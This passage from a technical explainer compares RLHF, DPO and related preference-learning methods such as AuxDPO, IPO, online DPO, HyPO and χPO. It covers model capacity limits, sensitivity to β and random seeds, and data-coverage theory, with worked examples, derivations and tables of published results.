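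AuxDPO nevertheless did better than DPO, IPO and DPOP in 11 of 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, judged by how often the model gave the better response the higher score. IPO won the other. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages training from lowering the winning response's probability. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench v2, with about 1,870 prompts that come with better and worse responses. Each model was trained either on 80 per cent of the benchmark itself or on UltraFeedback, a large public set of comparisons.

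Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 25.4 per cent when generating answers to MMLU-Pro before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1 per cent with DPO, 31.7 with IPO, 32.6 with DPOP and 39.3 with AuxDPO. The differences between methods were smaller after training on MMLU-Pro itself, where DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO just under 52. In the 8B runs, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

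If limited capacity holds DPO back, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues varied the trainable share of the network, with 20 random seeds per setting, and found a marked advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because AuxDPO's free offset for every response could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing mislabelled pairs. They also did not run two-stage RLHF on the language models, so the experiments do not show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF policy on those models.

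### When the reward model is the weaker one

So far RLHF has had the benefit of an accurate reward model, but a reward model has limited capacity too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, note that developers have paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They compare the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, scoring each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty:

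| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may win |

The following example shows that either RLHF or DPO can do better. Suppose the rewards are 12, 12 and 0, β = 1, the reference policy is uniform and all pairs are equally common. Suppose first that the policy is restricted to the one-parameter family from before, with θ between −2 and 2. The two best responses are tied, so DPO stays at θ = 0, where the expected reward is 8. RLHF goes to either end of the range. At θ = 2, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117, and the expected reward is about 10.6. RLHF makes one of the good responses much less likely because this policy cannot otherwise lower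 the probability of the bad one.

If the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, response 3's score must be midway between the other two. The best fit to the preferences gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the reference policy, whose expected reward is 8. DPO fits the preferences exactly and splits almost all the probability between the two good responses, for an expected reward of nearly 12.

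Gopalan and colleagues object that such an example depends on a tie between the best responses. With the tie, the natural-gradient step at θ = 0 is zero, so their local analysis does not detect RLHF's advantage. In the first version of the example, RLHF moves away from the reference policy only if the shared reward of the two good responses exceeds about 3β. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can move in the wrong direction even when every move is small, whereas Shi and colleagues show that it can fail to make a large move that would be beneficial.

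If both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, because they fit the same set of rewards to the same comparisons. An online version of DPO, which gathers new comparisons on responses from the current policy, can then do better than either. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO and RLHF both reach an expected reward of about 15.8, while online DPO reaches 21.0. This test somewhat favours online DPO, because it receives new labels and the reward model does not.

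Online sampling does not always help. In the example with tied rewards and a limited policy, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also stays at θ = 0, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the RLHF objective.

When the two models have different limits, which method does better depends on the details, and some of the examples are contrived. In one where RLHF does better, the reward model can express only one reward, which is wrong but happens to steer the policy away from the worst response.

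### Which limit is more likely?

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually harder to represent than the reward. A reward model scores a finished text, whereas a policy has to choose each token based on what is likely to follow. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, the second token is good 90 per cent of the time after first token *a* and 10 per cent of the time after first token *b*. The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but at β = 1 the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of *a* over *b* by (0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9), or about 2.17. Unlike the reward model, the policy has to represent this interaction between the reward and the reference policy's probabilities.

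The same interaction can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features, while the matching policy depends on all of them. A reward model that uses at most k features has a squared error of order k log(d)/n after n comparisons, compared with d/n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. But finding the best k features is computationally hard in general. They also analyse a practical alternative, but its proven error bound, of order √(k log(d)/n), shrinks more slowly as n grows. Their lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², where the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's, so they prove an advantage only for the method that is hard to compute.

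Shi and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on a public set of safety comparisons, using another model's scores as the true reward and three seeds per setting. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and online DPO won when only the reward model was. With both limited, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. In separate runs with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

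They see the same pattern in published comparisons on larger models. RLHF beat DPO on the Tulu 2 models when it had a good reward model, but DPO beat RLHF in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. These studies were not designed to vary capacity alone, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled runs.

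## How much does the result vary with the random seed and the training settings?

Most comparisons so far have been between exact solutions at a chosen β. In practice, developers must also choose the learning rate (the size of each training step) and many other settings, and different choices can produce different models. Even two runs with identical settings can produce different models, because training uses random numbers. The random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the initial values of any new parameters and the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which responses the model samples, and therefore which rewards it receives.

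### How β magnifies small differences

As Slocum and colleagues showed for two responses, the exact RLHF or DPO policy raises preference probabilities to the power 1/β. This is because the policy's log-odds contain the reward difference divided by β, and under the Bradley–Terry model that difference is the log-odds of the preference. If p is the probability that people prefer y and the reference policy is even, then

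π(y)/π(y′) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, the policy's odds are the tenth power of the preference odds. Preference probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 give policy odds of about 7, 58 and 490. Here are the resulting probabilities of the preferred response:

| Preference p | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.599 | 0.982 |
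| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.881 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.983 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |

When labellers are evenly split between two responses, the policy's probability of giving the first response changes 1/β times as fast as p, the share of labels that favour it. With 100 labels, the standard error of p is five percentage points, so one developer could easily record 0.45 and another 0.55. At β = 0.1, the first developer's model would give that response 12 per cent of the time and the second's 88 per cent. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

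This instability reduces reward only slightly, because responses that are nearly tied have nearly equal rewards. By the earlier bound, a reward model that is off by at most δ lowers the penalised objective by at most 2δ, whatever the value of β. But two equally rewarded responses may still differ in ways that matter to users, such as which of two products they recommend.

IPO also divides by β but starts from probabilities instead of log-odds. For the same three preferences at β = 0.1, its odds are only about 1.6, 2.7 and 4.5.

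A DPO run may stop long before it reaches the solution. At β = 0.01, the solution requires log-ratios 100 times as large as the preference log-odds, and a few thousand small training steps may not move the model that far. The effect of β therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

### How much can one example matter?

For some models, a standard theorem limits how far the solution can move when one training example changes. Suppose a developer chooses parameters w to minimise

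F(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over n examples zᵢ. Each loss ℓ is convex in w, and moving from w to v changes it by at most L‖v − w‖. The penalty makes F strongly convex, which means that if w is its minimiser, then F(v) − F(w) ≥ (λ/2)‖v − w‖² for every v.

Now replace one example, z, with another, z′. Call the new objective F′ and its minimiser w′. Applying the inequality to each objective and adding the results gives

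λ‖w′ − w‖² ≤ [F(w′) − F(w)] + [F′(w) − F′(w′)].

The two objectives differ only in the replaced example, so everything else on the right cancels, leaving

(1/n) { [ℓ(w′; z) − ℓ(w; z)] + [ℓ(w; z′) − ℓ(w′; z′)] }.

Each square bracket is at most L‖w′ − w‖. Dividing by λ‖w′ − w‖ gives

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

If a reward model is linear in fixed features, and the difference between the feature vectors of any two compared responses has length at most 1, then the Bradley–Terry loss has L = 1. With 10,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, replacing one comparison moves the parameters, and the predicted reward difference for any such pair, by at most 0.02. The predicted preference moves by at most half a percentage point. But the exact policy divides the reward difference by β, so its odds of producing one response rather than the other can change by a factor of up to 1.22 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.01.

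With 100 comparisons, the bound on the parameters is 2, which is too loose to be useful. A larger λ tightens the bound but also pulls all the rewards towards zero. Replacing k examples moves the solution by at most k times the bound for replacing one, which gives a crude limit on the damage from deliberately chosen flips.

F has only one minimiser, so any two runs that reach it return the same parameters, whatever their seeds. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights and can have many minima, even with the usual small penalty on the weights. Training also normally stops before reaching any of them. The theorem therefore does not cover how one example or the seed affects a network.

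*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) agenda for its Alignment Project, includes the question "how much do generalisation behaviours depend on randomness in the initialization". Another question is which training conditions, including the order of the data, reliably lead to particular kinds of solution. AISI lists both as established problems, on which some work already exists.

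### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the seed matters for reward models. They pre-trained T5, an older language model, with five different seeds at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pre-trained model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. On held-out data like the training data, accuracy varied little between these reward models, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

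The models agreed much less about which of several new responses was best. Given 16 candidate summaries of a Reddit post, two of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the same one 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pre-training seed and 40 per cent if they did not. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6 per cent of the time.

Some of those disagreements must be between summaries of similar quality, so the scores better show how much the disagreements matter. When a model chose from 64 summaries, its own score for its choice was 2.21 above the average for a random summary. The gain was 1.96 when models with a different fine-tuning seed scored the summaries, and 1.68 when the scoring models had a different pre-training seed. About 11 per cent of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the fine-tuning run, and about 24 per cent to the combination of pre-training and fine-tuning.

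Eisenstein and colleagues describe such reward models as underspecified, because the training data do not determine how they score unfamiliar responses. In a linear reward model trained without a penalty, for example, gradient descent changes the parameters only in directions in which some compared responses differ. In every other direction, the parameters keep their random starting values, which do not affect the training loss but do affect scores for new kinds of response.

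*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested a similar setup, with ten reward models that shared the frozen body of Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model, and had only 2,048 trainable parameters each. Although all ten learned from the same data, the variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. This probably overstates the disagreement that matters, since some of it may come from models adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, which doesn't change which response they prefer. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with a small penalty that kept each pair's rewards centred near zero.

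Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a policy against one reward model during RLHF made the reward models' rankings of the policy's new responses less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Averaging the scores of five models helped, although it cannot remove errors that all five share. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to choose the best of 64 candidate summaries, its choice beat the fine-tuned policy's ordinary output 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five with different pre-training seeds raised it to 90.0 per cent.

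### Learning rate, β and numerical precision

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on grids of learning rates and β values. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates models by their wins and losses. With that gap, the better model should win about 84.5 per cent of comparisons. DPO improved the model by only 176 points over its rating before preference training, and the worst settings made it worse than it was before that training.

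Good settings for one model were often poor for another. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine settings by chat quality at every model size. The rankings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. When they switched to another preference dataset, the setting that had been best overall for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst of the nine. On average, choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave a result about halfway between the best and worst. A partial run on the target model was a better guide, since rankings after about 30 per cent of training correlated with the final ones at 0.63 to 0.90.

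Each setting was run with only one seed, so random variation may explain some of the changes in ranking, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 295 points.

Small values of β did best on their main dataset, where the overall winner at every size used 0.01, the lowest value in the shared grid. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 falling from 19.2 per cent at β = 0.01 to 10.4 at 0.05 and 6.6 at 0.80. Tuning for benchmark scores can therefore lead developers to the values at which the exact solution is most sensitive to errors in the preferences. The search can also cover a wide range. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tested seven values from 0.005 to 1, so the exponent 1/β ranged from 1 to 200.

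Reinforcement learning for reasoning often has no KL penalty, in which case β plays no part, but other settings can still matter a great deal. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and estimated the ceiling it would approach with more computing. Using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised that ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different token probabilities, and the update depends on the ratio between them. Three independent runs suggested an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the ceiling, much less than the 0.09 gain from higher precision. Several other choices, such as how to normalise rewards, mainly changed how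 quickly the model approached the ceiling.

### How far apart are repeated runs?

Scores can vary even without retraining, because the model samples its answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME 2024, where one more correct answer out of 30 adds over three points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolates the effect of training by using a fixed test and having the model always choose the most probable next token. Changing only the training seed still produced variation about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for the benchmark.

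Most of the other recent figures come from researchers checking that their own method's gains were not due to chance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports repeated DPO runs that train a model to describe its own internal activity. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports repeated runs of two other preference methods, SimPO, which needs no reference policy, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad.

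Most of the reinforcement learning runs use GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) cover mathematics, and *PRIOR* (2026) covers questions about images. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports similar checks for programming, and *SD-Search* (2026) for answering questions with a search engine.

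| Source | Training and model size | Seeds | Result (SD = standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | DPO, 4B | 5 | Gain of 0.089, SD 0.010 |
| *CaveBench* | SimPO, 9B | 2 | 57.2% and 57.2% |
| *CaveBench* | KTO, 9B | 2 | 47.8% and 50.3% |
| *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation* | GRPO, 3B | 5 | 39.2%, SD 0.7 points |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | GRPO, 7B | 3 | 7.6%, 8.4% and 8.7% |
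| *PRIOR* | GRPO, 7B, first starting model | 3 | 69.6%, SD 0.2 points |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO, 7B, second starting model | 3 | 67.5%, SD 1.1 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7B | 3 per setting | SD about 0.7–1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32B | 3 per setting | SD up to 0.5 points |
| *SD-Search* | Reinforcement learning, 3B | 5 | 42.8%, SD 0.8 points |

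Scores averaged over a whole test typically differ by about a point or less between the reinforcement learning runs. The standard deviations are uncertain because there are so few seeds. In *PRIOR*, one starting model's standard deviation is nearly six times the other's, but a ratio at least this extreme would occur about 6 per cent of the time even if the true values were equal (assuming normally distributed scores).

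Averages can also hide larger differences between runs. On the four-event questions in *CaveBench*, the two KTO runs scored 35.0 and 41.5 per cent, a gap of 13 answers out of 200. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the GRPO run with the lowest single-attempt accuracy (7.6 per cent) solved the most problems when allowed 256 attempts (47.8 per cent). The paper's main experiment used that run's seed to compare GRPO with a new variant, which scored a percentage point higher on a single attempt. With the other two seeds, the variant scored slightly lower than GRPO on a single attempt, but it solved more problems at 256 attempts with all three seeds.

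Behaviour that the training does not directly target can vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports supervised fine-tuning runs with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but the harmfulness score varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

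DPO may be less sensitive to the seed than some alternatives. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five post-training sequences on three models, with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and DPO had the lowest on all three models. DPO also barely varied between seeds in the earlier toy experiment. Neither result shows that DPO is stable when the labels change.

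The number of runs a developer needs depends on s, the standard deviation between seeds. If s is known, a developer needs about 16(s/d)² runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of d points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. When s is one point, as in several of the table's reinforcement learning results, detecting a two-point gain takes about four runs per method. It would take about 100 if s were five points.

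## How much of the response space must the data cover?

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B to a prompt but never see a third response, C. With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the difference between r(A) and r(B) exactly, say 1, but learns nothing about r(C). Rewards of 1, 0 and −5 for A, B and C fit the data as well as rewards of 1, 0 and 5. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the resulting policy gives C a probability of 0.002 under the first set of rewards and 0.976 under the second. DPO also leaves π(C) undetermined, because its loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B).

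Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one response is known. Fixing one reward removes the arbitrary constant, but the best-fitting reward is unique only if a chain of comparisons also links all the responses. Here, setting r(B) to zero puts no new constraint on r(C).

### Measuring coverage

Most of this theory assumes that both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, then measure how well the data cover a policy π by

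C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π.

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the coefficient is 2 for a policy that always answers A and 100 for one that always answers C.

Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only for the policy that the developer hopes to match, while all-policy coverage requires one for every policy in the class. In this example, the single-policy coefficient is 2 if the developer wants to do at least as well as "always A", but the all-policy coefficient is 100. Some theorems use the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) instead of the average. For a policy that answers A 90 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent, the average ratio is 2.62 and the largest is 10.

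Real texts are far too numerous to cover one by one. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Learning about such responses has to rely on their similarity to others. If the reward is linear in a feature vector φ(y), a comparison carries information about the direction x = φ(y) − φ(y′). The relative condition number is the largest value, over all weight vectors w, of

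E_target[(w · x)²] / E_data[(w · x)²],

where the target pairs set the policy's responses against a fixed baseline response.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example in which three responses, A, B and C, have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and annotators compare only A and B. The difference between C and A points the same way as the difference between B and A and is twice as long, so the relative condition number for a policy that always gives C is 4, although no comparison includes C. If the reward weights are 1 and 10, the responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and DPO with β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.989. (The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make C the worst response.) If C's true reward were 0, breaking the linear pattern, the data and the trained policy would be the same, but training would lower the average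 reward from 2.17 to 0.06.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses that shared 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, each of 500 responses had its own parameter and only half of the responses were compared. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the comparisons gave no information about them.

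That seems to contradict the theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) that DPO never changes the probability of a response missing from the data. The theorem is right that DPO receives no direct signal about such a response. In a policy with a separate score for each response, training leaves the missing response's score unchanged, but normalising the scores can still raise or lower its probability. For example, if C is missing from the data, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and training raises A's log-score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, then C's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.133. With a uniform reference policy, the same update lowers it from 0.333 to 0.307.

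### Accurate on average, wrong after optimisation

A reward model can have a tiny average error on its training distribution and still produce a bad policy. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The reward model is exact for A and B but scores C at 5, so its average absolute error under the reference policy is 0.005. At β = 1, training raises the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.68. At β = 0.5, the trained policy answers C 84 per cent of the time, and the average true reward drops to 0.14, while the average predicted reward is 4.34.

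A short derivation shows when this cannot happen. Let e(y) be the reward error on response y, and let ε² be the average of e(y)² under the reference policy. The average error under another policy π is

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ √(C(π) ε²),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, ε² is 0.025 and C(π) is about 706 at β = 0.5, so the bound is 4.20. The actual error is also 4.20, because all of it falls on one response. For a policy with a coefficient of 2, the bound would be 0.22. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for errors in reward differences, which are all that comparisons can reveal.

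The mean squared error must therefore be small relative to 1/C(π). C(π) is at most one over the smallest reference probability, so a sufficiently accurate reward model would be safe for every policy. But when that probability is something like 10⁻³⁰, no developer could reach the required accuracy by treating each text separately.

Guaranteeing a small suboptimality gap requires the reward model's error to be small under both the comparison policy and the trained policy. A developer can often choose a comparison policy that the data cover well. But optimisation tends to select policies whose rewards the model overestimates, so unless it is further restrained, the guarantee has to allow for the trained policy being the worst-covered one in the class.

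### Pessimism

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* contains an example where the usual fitted reward leads to a bad choice however much data the developer collects. Its reward is linear with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
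| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between 2 and 3. Response 2 wins that single comparison about 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight becomes positive, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward picks response 1 or 2, both at least 1.0 worse than response 4. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

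A pessimistic method instead scores each policy by the lowest reward still plausible given the data, and picks the policy with the highest score. Responses 1 and 2 now score badly, because their rewards depend on a weight that only one comparison measures. Response 4's reward depends on the second weight, which all the other comparisons measure. Annotators never saw response 4, but with n = 1,000 and response 3 as the baseline, the relative condition number is about 1.001 for response 4 and 1,001 for response 1.

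The general guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ K √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²] × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

- K is a universal constant, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons.
- γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the assumed limits on features and weights allow, where p is a preference probability.
- B limits the length of the weight vector, and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible (I is the identity matrix).
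- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the compared pairs, and so records which directions the data cover.
- φ* is the average feature vector of the comparison policy's responses, and v is a fixed baseline such as the features of a common response.

The last factor measures how well the data cover the comparison policy alone. If it is at most Λ, the gap shrinks at the rate Λ√(d/n), and the paper proves that no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

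This result applies to linear rewards. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's bound on the estimation error does not shrink to zero as n grows, and the pessimistic method is hard to implement with a neural network. The paper suggests that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF provides some of the same protection.

### Why RLHF can manage with less coverage than DPO

Song and colleagues call RLHF online because it samples from the current policy, even if it collects no new labels. They prove that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, which trains only on the recorded pairs.

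RLHF penalizes divergence from the reference policy on any response the policy generates, whereas DPO penalizes it only on responses in the data. Suppose the data compare only responses A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half and a third response, C, zero. If the rewards of A and B are 1 and 0 and β = 1, the RLHF target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0. Multiplying the first two by e^(−0.1) and giving C the remaining 0.095 leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, so the DPO loss is unchanged too. But the KL divergence from the reference policy becomes infinite, because the policy now sometimes produces C, which the reference policy never does.

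As before, the RLHF policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on its own objective, so if every learned reward lies between −R and R, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues derive these bounds on the gap in the KL-penalised objective:

- For DPO, gap ≤ K × C_all × √ε.
- For RLHF, gap ≤ K × C_local × √ε.

Here K is a constant and ε is the mean squared reward error under the reference policy, computed with DPO's implicit reward in the first case. C_all is the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over all policies, and C_local is the largest ratio over policies whose KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Even with full coverage, ε can be large if the policy class is small, as in the earlier three-response example.

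The difference is smaller for real models. A language model gives almost every text some positive probability, so the divergence is normally large rather than infinite. C_local can also be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the allowed divergence is 20, which lets the policy always give a response whose reference probability is two in a billion, a ratio of nearly 500 million. The proof also assumes that the reward model is bounded, but not that the implicit reward is. Song and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, and they acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way without such a limit.

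To test whether missing KL control explains DPO's disadvantage against RLHF, a method called HyPO adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples, without new labels. On a summarisation task with three seeds, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent. Ordinary RLHF still did better than HyPO on this task, so missing KL control probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

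### A penalty that grows with the uncertainty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is a factor of 485 million. Their alternative adds a chi-squared penalty,

½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = ½ (C(π) − 1),

which limits the factor to around 1 + R/β, or 21.

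This penalty grows with C(π), the same quantity that limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the reward. That gain is at most about √C(π) × ε and the penalty is roughly βC(π), so the net gain is at most about ε²/(4β), however poorly the data cover the policy.

The resulting method, χPO, changes one part of the DPO loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of z = π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO has z + log z, and it also clips the difference between the winner's and loser's terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy π*,

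gap ≲ V e^(2R) √[C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n] + β C(π*) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn),

where ≲ leaves out constant factors. V is the largest difference between implicit rewards that the policy class allows, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of comparisons. The first term is estimation error, the second is the cost of staying near the reference policy, and the third is the damage from exploiting reward errors. With the best β, only the first term matters. Choosing that β requires knowing C(π*), and without this knowledge the guarantee grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

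The theorem shows that poor coverage of other policies need not matter, but the number of comparisons it calls for is too large to guide data collection. With R = 1, V = 2, C(π*) = 2 and log(|Π|/δ) = 10, a gap of 0.1 would take about 437,000 comparisons, and the requirement grows exponentially with R. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty.

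Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a safe response that has a reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. Two rare responses have a reference probability of 1/(2n) each. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and everything else has a reward of 0. The developer knows all of this except which rare response is the good one. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 13.5 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the developer may then choose the wrong reward function. These are the results when that happens, with the gap measured against always giving the safe response:

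| β | KL: safe response | KL: bad rare response | KL: gap | χPO: safe response | χPO: bad rare response | χPO: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.478 | 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.866 | 0.128 | 0.067 | 0.957 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 0.145 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.874 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The KL columns apply to both DPO and exactly optimised RLHF, so sampling from the policy does not help here. In this example, however, setting β to 1/log n (the last row) makes the KL penalty's gap shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no β works for DPO. They also show that adding an SFT term to DPO, a popular remedy, does not give the single-policy guarantee unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

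DPO often lowers the probabilities of winning and losing responses together. In the example, every response in the data becomes less likely at β = 0.05 because the policy has moved to a response that nobody compared. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure, but Song and colleagues show that it can be desirable when the features point correctly to a better unseen response. Because the probabilities fall in both cases, a developer has to inspect what the model now generates to tell whether it has improved.

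Single-policy guarantees also depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that they are impossible for general preferences, which may contain cycles.

### Better winners or worse losers?

Developers can influence coverage by choosing which responses to put in the data. Pan and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected response in each pair matters more for DPO. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after supervised fine-tuning, and used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted five responses per prompt from best to worst. They then varied one side of the pair while holding the other fixed, with three seeds per setting. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7 per cent:

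| Chosen / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 2.9. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects in a further test. Widening the gap with the chosen responses held fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, but improving the chosen responses with the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

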